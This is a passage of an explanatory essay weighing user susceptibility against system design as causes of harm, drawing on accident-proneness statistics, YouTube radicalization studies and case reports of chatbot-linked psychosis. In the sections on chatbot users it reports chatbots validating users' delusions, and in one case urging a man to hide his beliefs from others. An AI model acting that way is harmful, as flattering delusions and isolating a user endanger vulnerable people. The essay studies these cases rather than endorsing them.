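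The pattern also changes which remedy looks stronger. Among susceptible users of the agreeable system, making them robust would prevent 93% of the harm, while giving them a cautious system would prevent 83%. Across all 100,000 users, making every susceptible person robust would prevent 41% of the harm, while giving everyone a cautious system would prevent 65%. The comparisons differ because the first remedy can't help people who are already robust.

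So even if most harmed users had no psychiatric history, that would not refute the trait view's claim that susceptibility matters. In this example, susceptibility raises the risk enormously, yet most harmed users are robust. If the share of susceptible users were slightly higher, at 7%, they would account for over half of the harms. You can't tell how dangerous susceptibility is from a count of harmed users unless you also know how common it is among all users.

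### Why repeated harm does not prove a fixed trait

If researchers found that a few users had most of the harmful episodes, such as nights of panic after long conversations, they might naturally conclude that these users were vulnerable all along. Industrial psychologists drew a similar conclusion about factory workers a century ago. Rorotoko's *Accident Prone* (2009) recounts how they noticed that a few employees had a large share of the accidents and began looking for accident-prone people to move, protect or fire.

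The idea had statistical support. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) examined five weeks of accident records for 648 women who made explosive shells. If all the women had faced the same constant risk, accidents per woman would have followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that chance alone produces. About 406 women would have had no accidents and 8 would have had three or more. Instead, 447 had none and 26 had three or more.

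Greenwood and Yule got a much better fit by giving each woman her own constant risk and letting the risks vary along a skewed curve, now called a gamma distribution. The resulting accident counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which predicted 442 women with no accidents and 21 with three or more. They had also considered a process in which everyone starts with the same risk and having an accident changes the risk of another. They thought both processes probably operated in reality, but the equations for the second were too laborious to be of much practical use.

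In 1943 the mathematician William Feller pointed out that the two kinds of process can produce the same distribution. He called the fixed-proneness case "apparent contagion", because one accident only seems to bring on another, and called the other case "true contagion".

An invented example with chatbot users shows how this happens. Suppose users average 0.5 harmful episodes a year. If each user's proneness is fixed, the gamma distribution of their rates also has a shape parameter, which is lower when risks are more uneven. With a shape of 0.5, half the users have rates below 0.23 episodes a year and one in ten has a rate above 1.35. The probability that a user has no episodes in a year is (k/(k + m))^k, where k is the shape and m the mean. In this example, it is 0.5^0.5, or 70.7%.

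Now suppose instead that all users are identical at the start. Each has a rate of 0.347 episodes a year, and every episode permanently adds 0.693 to that user's rate. The first episode therefore triples the risk. The probability of getting through the year without an episode is e^(−0.347), which is also 70.7%. The rest of the distribution matches too:

| Episodes in a year | Fixed proneness, users per 1,000 | Equal start, each episode raises the risk | Same constant risk for everyone |
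|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 707 | 707 | 607 |
| 1 | 177 | 177 | 303 |
| 2 | 66 | 66 | 76 |
| 3 or more | 50 | 50 | 14 |

The counts rule out the same constant risk for everyone, but they can't show whether some people were vulnerable from the start or became vulnerable through early bad luck. The second is a simple form of the produced-vulnerability view. For instance, an episode might leave someone sleeping badly or cut off from a friend who would have helped the next time.

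Following users for longer may not settle the matter. In the second year, the 1,000 users would have another 500 episodes under fixed proneness and 1,000 under the simple after-effects process, but people may also become more careful with experience, which would offset the rise. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, discuss a model with both effects, in which the risk depends on past accidents and on the length of exposure. If the rate after *n* episodes and *t* years is (0.5 + *n*)/(1 + *t*), the model matches fixed proneness exactly. As *Pólya-Lundberg Process* explains, a single process can then be described in either way, so researchers could not tell which description was true even if they knew the exact date of every episode.

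Differences in harm between users could also come from unequal exposure. In *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents*, Venezian used a model in which drivers differ in both their exposure to risk and their proneness to accidents. Similarly, someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day could have more harmful episodes than someone who uses it for ten minutes, even if an hour of use is equally risky for both.

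### What random assignment can separate

Researchers can test whether the system contributes to harm by randomly assigning people to different versions of it. In a large trial, this puts about the same number of vulnerable people in each group, even if nobody knows who they are.

Suppose the researchers give half the users an agreeable chatbot and half a cautious one for a year, then give everyone the cautious one for a second year. In the fixed-proneness case, assume that the cautious chatbot halves each user's risk. In the after-effects case, assume that it halves the starting risk but that each episode still adds 0.693 to the rate. The simple versions of the two processes then predict:

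| Episodes per 1,000 users | First year | Second year, all on the cautious chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proneness, agreeable chatbot first | 500 | 250 |
| Fixed proneness, cautious chatbot throughout | 250 | 250 |
| After-effects, agreeable chatbot first | 500 | 750 |
| After-effects, cautious chatbot throughout | 250 | 500 |

The first year establishes that the chatbot matters, but its results would look the same under both processes. If proneness is fixed, the groups should not differ in the second year, because they contain equally prone people who are now using the same chatbot. A remaining gap would mean that the first year had changed some users. If there were no gap in either year, the trait view would have passed a fairly demanding test.

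In a real trial, the second-year gap could shrink or vanish if the users who suffered most in the first year dropped out. An after-effect might fade within weeks, so the researchers would have to measure soon after the switch. They could ethically study only mild harms this way, so the trial would not show whether psychosis or suicidal thinking follows the same pattern.

Researchers also can't randomly assign people to be susceptible. A trial could measure how much harm a cautious chatbot prevents in people with and without a history of mania. But the claim that robustness would remove 93% of the harm would rest on a comparison between susceptible and robust people, who may also differ in income, medication or number of friends. Evidence about the system's contribution can therefore be much stronger than evidence about the user's.

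### What remains of the trait view

A defender of the trait view can accept all of this and reply that the view does not depend on dividing the harm. Researchers may still be able to predict which users are most at risk, even if nobody can say how much of one man's breakdown was due to him, and a company can use those predictions.

The invented rates support this reply. Susceptible users have five times the risk of robust users with the cautious system and 15 times the risk with the agreeable one, so knowing who is susceptible helps with either. If a company could perfectly identify the susceptible 5% and give only them the cautious system, it would prevent 2.5 of the 6.8 yearly harms among 100,000 users of the agreeable system. Giving everyone the cautious system would prevent 4.4, so the targeted change would achieve more than half the benefit.

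Bates and Neyman suggested how prediction might work when the harm is too severe to observe repeatedly. They noted that an airplane pilot's first serious accident is often the last, so they asked whether minor accidents could identify people at risk of major ones. They assumed that each person's expected number of minor accidents is a fixed multiple of their expected number of severe ones. Under that assumption, they calculated that selecting people by their minor accidents could have a substantial effect in at least some cases. They called the assumption far-reaching and had no data that tested it directly. A company would likewise have to check whether a sign such as all-night conversations predicts breakdowns.

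Successful prediction still wouldn't confirm that the trait was fixed. In both simple versions of the repeated-episode example, users who had three episodes in the first year should have seven times as many in the second as users who had none. According to Rorotoko, supervisors lowered accident rates by identifying workers who had repeated accidents, even though statisticians later doubted that accident proneness was a lasting trait.

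Predictions can also fail when the product changes. A company might find that anxious users are at greatest risk from one version, then release another that is gentle with anxiety but encourages grandiose ideas. Confident people who had seemed safe might then be most at risk. As with Lewontin's fruit flies, a ranking of individuals in one environment may not hold in another, so the company would need to retest its predictions after every major update.

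## What research on recommender systems and radicalization shows

Researchers had much the same dispute about YouTube several years before the one about chatbots. In a 2018 *New York Times* article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century," because its recommendations kept offering viewers more extreme versions of what they had just watched. This idea, known as the rabbit hole, is a form of the produced-vulnerability view, since it holds that people with ordinary opinions start watching and end up with extreme ones. Skeptics replied that people with extreme opinions were using YouTube to find videos they already agreed with, which is the trait view applied to politics.

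Several kinds of study have tested these claims, and they differ in what they hold fixed.

| Kind of study | Viewer | Feed | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment trails and browsing records | Real people choosing freely | Whatever the platform served | Where people went |
| Automated accounts | A fixed script | Whatever the platform served | What the platform offers a given kind of viewer |
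| Counterfactual bots | A real person's history, then either that person's next choices or a script | Whatever the platform served | The gap between a person's choices and the platform's suggestions |
| Feed experiments | Real people, assigned at random | Changed by the researchers | What a change in the feed does to people |

Nearly all of these studies measure viewing or political attitudes, so they are better evidence about exposure and opinion than about serious harm.

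### Comment trails and the first replies

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of radicalization on YouTube. They gathered more than 72 million comments from 349 channels and sorted the political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" were academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The Alt-lite flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the Alt-right openly promoted them.

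The researchers then followed people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder groups. By 2018, about 12% of those they could still track had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had started on large media channels. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had at some earlier point commented only on the milder groups' videos.

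The trail of comments is good evidence that people moved toward more extreme channels, but it doesn't show why. Someone who drifted to the right after losing a job or making new friends would leave the same trail as someone who had followed YouTube's suggestions.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations in mid-2019 and simulated a viewer who clicked through them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, the simulated viewer came across an Alt-right channel about one time in 25. With video recommendations, it was about one time in 2,000. The researchers drew no strong conclusions about the algorithm from this, partly because the recommendations they collected were not personalized.

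Soon afterward, in a reply of sorts, Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev found that the algorithm tended to favor mainstream media over radical or fringe channels, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026). But their simulated viewers had no watch history either. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) object in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* that such studies probably underestimate how often the algorithm leads people to extreme videos. On the joint-cause view, the lack of watch history is a serious flaw, because it leaves the system no user inclination to act on.

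In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Munger and Phillips (2022) argue that YouTube made it cheap to start a channel, which let creators supply far-right videos to people who had already wanted them but had found nothing like them on television. They wrote that "the audience already existed," in a passage that Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes in a response to the paper. Their main evidence is that viewing of far-right videos had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote such videos.

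A fall in viewing under the old algorithm is some evidence against the claim that the algorithm was the main cause of that viewing. It is weaker evidence about individuals, since total viewing can fall while a few thousand people watch more and more.

The demand account also differs from the trait view more than it first appears. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) develops it into a theory of how creators respond to likes, views and comments. A creator who notices that the angriest videos get the most views will make angrier ones, and the audience gets used to them. Munger describes this as audiences and creators "radicalizing each other." If so, the platform partly shapes viewers' inclinations, even if the recommendation algorithm doesn't change them.

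### What people watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, used browsing records from a representative panel of more than 300,000 Americans, which include viewers who never comment. On average, people did not watch more radical videos over the months or during a session, and those who watched them tended to visit similar sites elsewhere on the web. Between 36% and 41% of the views came through links from outside YouTube. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary, some individuals did become more radical, but the study found little sign that recommendations had caused it.

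*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combines browsing records with survey answers, because browsing records alone don't show what viewers believed beforehand. Between July and December 2020, a browser extension recorded the YouTube videos that 1,181 Americans watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. Of these participants, 851 had also answered a 2018 survey about hostility toward women and Black people.

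Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched one from an "alternative" channel, a milder category that includes Joe Rogan's. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Participants' earlier attitudes strongly predicted what they watched. The statistical model predicted that an otherwise typical participant would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week with the lowest score for hostile sexism and 383 minutes a week with the highest.

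Chen and colleagues also defined the rabbit hole strictly. A participant had to follow a recommendation from a less extreme type of channel to an alternative or extremist video, without subscribing to the channel that posted it or any other of its type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits, but to 3% of participants. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put YouTube's American audience at more than 250 million people. If the 3% rate held for all of them, it would have happened to about 7.5 million within a few months, although many might have watched only one such video and soon forgotten it.

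These results give the trait view some of its best support, because the researchers measured susceptibility about two years before they recorded the viewing. The attitudes were also stable, with a correlation between the 2018 and 2020 answers of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism.

But even a stable attitude may not have been there from the start. Chen and colleagues point out that YouTube's earlier recommendations may have made some participants more resentful before they were surveyed in late 2018. The concentration of viewing among a few people doesn't prove that their resentment came first, just as repeated accidents don't prove that a person is inherently accident-prone.

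The recommendations also depended heavily on the viewer. Participants watching mainstream news or non-political videos rarely saw suggestions for alternative or extremist channels. When they watched an alternative channel, 48% of the suggestions were for other alternative videos. People more inclined to watch this material were offered more of it, as the joint-cause view would predict.

### Automated accounts with a history

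Researchers can't use browsing records alone to separate what a viewer wanted from what the platform suggested, because each affects the other. They can get around this by replacing the viewer with a program that always behaves the same way.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) created 100,000 automated accounts for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one part of a political spectrum that ran from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded what YouTube showed on the account's homepage and had the account follow 20 "up next" recommendations in a row.

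YouTube gave these accounts more of what they had watched. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing accounts and very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing ones. Videos further along the recommendation trail were hardly more extreme. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing ones. The paper's 2022 version reported that recommendations led users to "increasingly radical content." The published version no longer describes the rise in extremity as meaningful.

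A second measure, based on earlier researchers' lists of channels they classed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic, was less reassuring. These channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. Although none of the accounts had watched such a channel before, 36% encountered at least one. The share was 40% among very right-wing accounts and 32% among centrist ones, so a viewer didn't need an extreme history to come across this material. The lists are broad, though, and include socialist and religious conservative channels along with white nationalist ones.

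Unlike real people, an automated account accepts every suggestion. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by comparing automated viewing with real people's choices. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, they ran four bots that watched the person's first 60 videos in order. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. Of the other three, one always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

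Since YouTube had seen the same history from all four bots, any later difference came from the choice of videos. The researchers called this difference the user's preference:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

A positive number means the person went further than YouTube's suggestions would have led. The baseline estimate was positive for all three rules: 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion and 0.016 for the rest of the sidebar. These gaps are modest, since one standard deviation of the partisan scores was 0.08. They were wider for people who had watched more far-right videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap for the top suggestion, so 20 more would add about 0.06. For centrist viewers, the bots and the person watched similar kinds of videos.

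The recommender pulled the heaviest far-right viewers back toward the center, the opposite of what Tufekci feared. This is a joint effect, because what the recommender does depends on who is watching. The finding rests on just 17 histories, but the pattern was similar in a larger group of moderately heavy viewers and in a separate experiment with far-left viewers.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had bots watch videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switch to a centrist's. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and they lasted longer there if the bot had a longer far-right history.

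The bots ran in early 2023, so they can't show how YouTube behaved before 2019. A deeper limitation is that the method compares what a viewer wants now with what YouTube suggests now, so it treats any earlier influence of the algorithm as part of the viewer's own preference. If a man's taste for far-right videos grew out of three years of following recommendations, the method would still count his next 60 choices as his own preference. Bots can't fill this gap, because they have no opinions (θ in Carroll and colleagues' notation) for a video to change.

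### Changing the feed for real people

Only an experiment on people can show whether a feed changes them. The largest such experiments took place during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In one, published in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. They detected no effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. In another, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with one that put the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change over the three months. A third experiment, which removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, also had no detectable effect on opinions.

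Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison feed may have contained less of it than usual.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube that the researchers built. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions, up to four times. Some participants got two suggestions that agreed with the last video and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

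The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points. Attitudes barely moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only significant shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among one group of moderates, both in a single one of the three experiments. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Which sequence they watched made no detectable difference to their views.

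What the posts in a feed say may matter more than who wrote them. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democracy up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people on X. Moving the posts down made people feel about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people feel about two points colder.

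A larger study suggests that this result was not due to chance. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) recruited 9,386 social media users between July and October 2024 and tested five alternative ways of ranking their feeds, four of them designed to reduce polarization. Three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. Polarization fell, and positive experiences on the platform and time spent there also changed. Mental health, another of the ten, did not change significantly.

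*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalized rankings with a reward for engagement increased both polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme material. A company that tested either feature alone might underestimate their combined effect.

### What these experiments could have missed

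Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to a small, highly susceptible group, and such harm could be large without anyone noticing. The smallest average shift their first three experiments could reliably detect was 0.02 to 0.04 on the attitude scale. Suppose slanted suggestions moved one participant in a hundred by 0.5, enough to turn a moderate into an extremist, and had no effect on anyone else. The average shift would be 0.005, at most a quarter of what the experiments could detect. An experiment with 2,500 participants would include about 25 such people, half of them in each group. If one person in 10,000 were at risk, even an experiment the size of Nyhan's would include only two or three.

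The experiments on attitudes also avoided the most dangerous material. Liu and colleagues ruled out white nationalism and vaccine skepticism on ethical grounds, and chose two subjects whose arguments most Americans had already heard. Ethics committees would be right to object to a trial that showed people neo-Nazi videos for a year, but without such trials the evidence is weakest for the material alleged to do the most harm.

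The Meta experiments may also have missed slow effects. Most participants had been using algorithmic feeds for years before the researchers changed their feeds. If those years had altered their opinions, three months with a different feed might not reverse the change.

An experiment on X provides some evidence for this concern. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on several current issues, but those who switched the other way did not become less conservative. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after leaving the algorithmic feed. Neither switch significantly affected how people felt about the other party.

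Ending the exposure did not undo its effect, so the Meta experiments are weaker evidence for the trait view than they look. Ideally, researchers would test a feed's effects on people who had never used one, but few such people remain.

### Why "only those already inclined" does not clear the algorithm

Studies of YouTube since 2019 agree fairly well that people with extreme views account for most of the viewing of extreme videos. This does not rule out the algorithm's responsibility, though defenders of the platform often conclude that it does.

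Suppose a feed doubles the time anybody spends on hateful videos. Someone who would otherwise watch none still watches none, while someone who would otherwise watch three hours a week now watches six. The feed causes all the extra viewing, but only people who were already inclined to watch do any of it. A survey would find that hateful attitudes predicted the viewing almost perfectly. This is the product form of the diathesis-stress model, which multiplies a person's predisposition by the stress they are exposed to.

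The feed may also have created the inclination. Someone who found a channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed in 2018 would appear in Chen's 2020 data as a committed subscriber who had not needed a recommendation to find it.

Neither argument shows that the algorithm did these things. On the first argument, the counterfactual bots are direct evidence against a strong push on YouTube in 2023, because a feed that doubled extreme viewing should not have suggested milder videos than its heaviest viewers chose. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also cite a study of the shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social network. Its users found similar material elsewhere, and their overall consumption of conspiratorial content hardly changed. If YouTube users behaved the same way, removing recommendations would change little for people determined to find such videos.

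The second argument is harder to test because it concerns an algorithm that no longer exists. On balance, the evidence favors the trait view as an explanation of who watches extremist videos on YouTube today, but it does not establish how those people came to want them.

Researchers have seldom tested directly whether extreme media affect susceptible people more than others. Far more studies have asked whether the viewer or the platform is to blame. A 2022 systematic review, *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, extracted 12 effects of exposure from experiments, but only four effects of exposure combined with an aggressive personality.

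### Feeds and people who are unwell

Eating disorders and depression may be a better comparison than political radicalization for a breakdown after months of chatbot use, because the outcome is an illness and the people at risk often know it.

In 2024 Scott Griffiths and coauthors compared about a million videos that TikTok showed over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 people without. The first group saw more than four times as many dieting videos and about 44 times as many videos promoting eating disorders. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, note that TikTok content related to eating disorders ranges from openly pro-disorder posts to ordinary videos about dieting and fitness. Many of these videos would not harm most viewers, so a rule against individual videos would miss much of what makes such a feed dangerous to a person with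 anorexia.

The comparison shows that the more susceptible group got far more of the risky material, but it doesn't establish that TikTok made anyone ill. Members of that group already had eating disorders, and the feed had presumably adapted to what they watched.

Interviews suggest how this happens. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, a 19-year-old woman describes opening Instagram for a break when she felt low and hesitating over a few videos that matched her mood, "and then it just spirals." Her hesitation is partly a symptom of her low mood, but a feed that treats watching time as a sign of interest will show her more of these videos whether she paused because she liked them or because they upset her.

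Self-selection could produce some of the same pattern without a recommender. *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* reports that people with worse symptoms read more negative text on the web, and that the symptoms and the reading influence each other. A person in a low mood would find negative pages with a search engine too, but a recommender saves them the search and keeps making suggestions after they stop looking.

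Some teenagers in *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* said that their feeds kept suggesting posts about self-harm or eating disorders after they had recovered. One had found self-harm content validating at 13 but later came to see it as harmful, and was upset when it kept appearing. These are recollections, but they fit the behavior of YouTube's homepage, which was slow to drop far-right videos after a bot with a long viewing history changed what it watched. The homepage adjusted only after the bot had watched many other videos. Someone who is trying to recover may not be able to scroll past dozens of triggering posts while the feed adjusts.

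*Normalizing toxicity* used accounts modeled on four types of young user to test how quickly a feed can change. Over five days, the share of misogynistic content on their "For You" pages rose from 13% to 56%. The share rose most steeply for the accounts based on loneliness and on radical views, and it kept rising for those two over the following days, while the other two began to get milder videos. Four profiles are too few for an exact estimate. The lonely profile, however, was not based on a political opinion. Its first videos expressed sympathy for lonely men, and only later ones blamed women, so the feed introduced a grievance that the profile did not start with.

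### What carries over to chatbots

The cautions about lasting effects and small groups at high risk apply directly to chatbots. The finding that recommendations now have very little influence on most YouTube viewers is much less useful for understanding chatbots, because a chatbot writes its content while a feed only selects it.

Most of the videos a feed can choose from are fairly moderate, so when a viewer starts from an extreme one, the next suggestion is likely to be closer to the middle. Liu and colleagues found that YouTube's real recommendations led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones. A chatbot doesn't choose its replies from an existing stock of mostly moderate items. If the user's last 50 messages are about a secret mathematical discovery, the chatbot's next reply will probably be about that too, although a developer can train it to push back.

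The demand account also applies differently to chatbots. For Munger and Phillips, creators need an audience large enough to be worth serving, and an extreme community forms around videos that many people watch. A chatbot will elaborate an idea that only one person believes. Outsiders can criticize a public video, and researchers can put its channel on a list, but nobody else sees a chatbot's reply unless the user shares it.

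The argument that susceptible people would have found the same thing elsewhere is plausible for the extremist videos in Chen's study, since about half of their views came from links outside YouTube. It is weaker for chatbots, which write new material for each user. A man who believes he has discovered a new law of physics could find a forum for amateur physicists, but not thousands of words written that night about his own equations.

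The counterfactual method is also harder to apply to chatbots. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could replay a person's next 60 videos because a video stays the same whoever watches it and whatever came before. Researchers could give the first 60 messages of a real conversation to two different chatbots and compare their next replies. But they couldn't then use the user's real 61st message, because it answered a reply that the two chatbots might not have given. To continue the conversation, they would need a live person or a simulated user.

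## What studies of chatbot users show

Most of the evidence about harm from chatbots comes from real people rather than automated accounts. Psychiatrists have described patients who became ill, and experimenters have randomly assigned volunteers to different chatbots. Choosing between the three views depends mostly on whether chatbots harm people who were not already vulnerable, and whether the harm changes when the chatbot changes but the users stay the same.

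The case reports and medical records concern serious illness, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The trials can show this, but they measure milder outcomes such as loneliness.

### People who became psychotic for the first time

The 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother had risk factors besides lost sleep and stimulants. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that she had depression and anxiety, took an antidepressant, and described herself as long prone to "magical thinking." She first used GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" at work. She was a medical professional who understood how language models work, so naivety about the technology is unlikely to explain her belief.

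Her relapse three months later is more informative because ChatGPT had by then moved her to GPT-5, released in August 2025, which she found "much harder to manipulate." Her delusions still returned after another stretch of poor sleep, largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues take this as support for the possibility that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. But she had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and a first episode may make a second easier to trigger. The relapse is therefore consistent with both the trait view and an illness that GPT-4o helped to start.

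A Danish man in his twenties had fewer risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and used no drugs. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, although his family remembered him sleeping less on one trip. In 2025 he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him. He spent five days in a closed ward, where he kept using ChatGPT. He never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, and seven months later he was well and working full time.

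The man is sure that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. They may be right, but he was also finishing a thesis while both his parents were seriously ill and another relative was dying. Mania often begins at about his age, sometimes under this kind of strain, and many people who develop it have no affected relatives. His case is good evidence that someone with no known predisposition can become psychotic during heavy chatbot use, but it can't show whether he would have become ill that spring without a chatbot.

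Other published cases vary in what else may have contributed to the illness. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer with no history of psychiatric illness or drug misuse, though several stressors had built up before her first episode and her mother had been treated for depression. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania followed heavy drug use, and treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the main cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. She came to hospital with a cold, a slight fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, symptoms that made a physical illness worth ruling out. *Chatbots,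 delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose doctors had diagnosed psychosis before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot.

Defenders of the trait view can nearly always find a possible risk factor in such histories. Pierre and colleagues list factors that a careful interview might reveal, including caffeine, recent stress, belief in the paranormal and a willingness to suspend disbelief, and most people have at least one of these. *Playing with the dials of belief* lists fewer features common in reported cases, such as insomnia, isolation and earlier signs of psychosis, but warns that patterns of online use and baseline vulnerability probably confound some of the links.

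*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that most reported patients have delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often accompany psychosis. If these were ordinary first episodes that happened to occur in chatbot users, you would expect the usual mix of symptoms. But delusions show up in chat logs more often than hallucinations do, so doctors and reporters may be more likely to connect a delusional patient's illness with a chatbot.

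### Medical records and reports of harm

Patient records are less selective than published cases because researchers can search the records of everyone in a hospital system. Aarhus University's *New research* summarizes a study in which Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the psychiatric records of about 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region, covering September 2022 to June 2025, for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT." Notes on 126 patients contained one of the terms, and in 38 of these patients chatbot use seemed to have made a mental illness worse. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and eating disorders.

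Everyone in this study had been in contact with psychiatric services, so it provides little evidence about people who were well. It probably also misses many cases, because Danish psychiatrists did not routinely ask about chatbots. A note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT doesn't show that the patient would have been better without it.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, came closer to testing who becomes ill. They searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They sorted 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder by how their notes mentioned AI. In 28 patients, chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. Another 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to look up recipes,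 and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 users whose chatbot use was harmless. A first psychotic episode can follow other mental health problems, so this difference is not strong evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients did too. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

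They suggest that the early phase of a psychotic illness may make people especially vulnerable to a chatbot. On this view, the harm has joint causes: the chatbot and a susceptibility that is temporary rather than lifelong. One weakness of the comparison is that doctors seeing a psychotic patient for the first time look hard for an explanation and may ask about the patient's phone use, while doctors who have treated someone's schizophrenia for ten years have less reason to ask. That difference alone would produce more first episodes among the cases doctors attribute to chatbots.

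*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm attributed to chatbots. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected them through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 of the reports, and in about half of those 102 the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four of the 185 reports described a suicide.

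Of the 95 people who described their own experience, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The figure across all reports was only 32%, which on its face counts against the trait view, but that total includes reports from relatives and friends, only 9% of which mentioned a diagnosis. Their form did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the 9% counts only those who happened to bring one up, and the first-hand reports are the better guide here. Just 8% of the people in the first-hand reports had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, however, so a doctor would not have told most of them to watch for psychosis.

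### Surveys of how common it is

In 2025 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how many people become psychotic through chatbot use. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it, without telling them the subject in advance. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent was close to about 150 people, which gives one case per 8,100 people, and rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year. To check the method, he also asked about friends with an identical twin and friends called Michael, and the answers were close to the known rates.

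Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough for him to sort:

| What the respondent said about the friend | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
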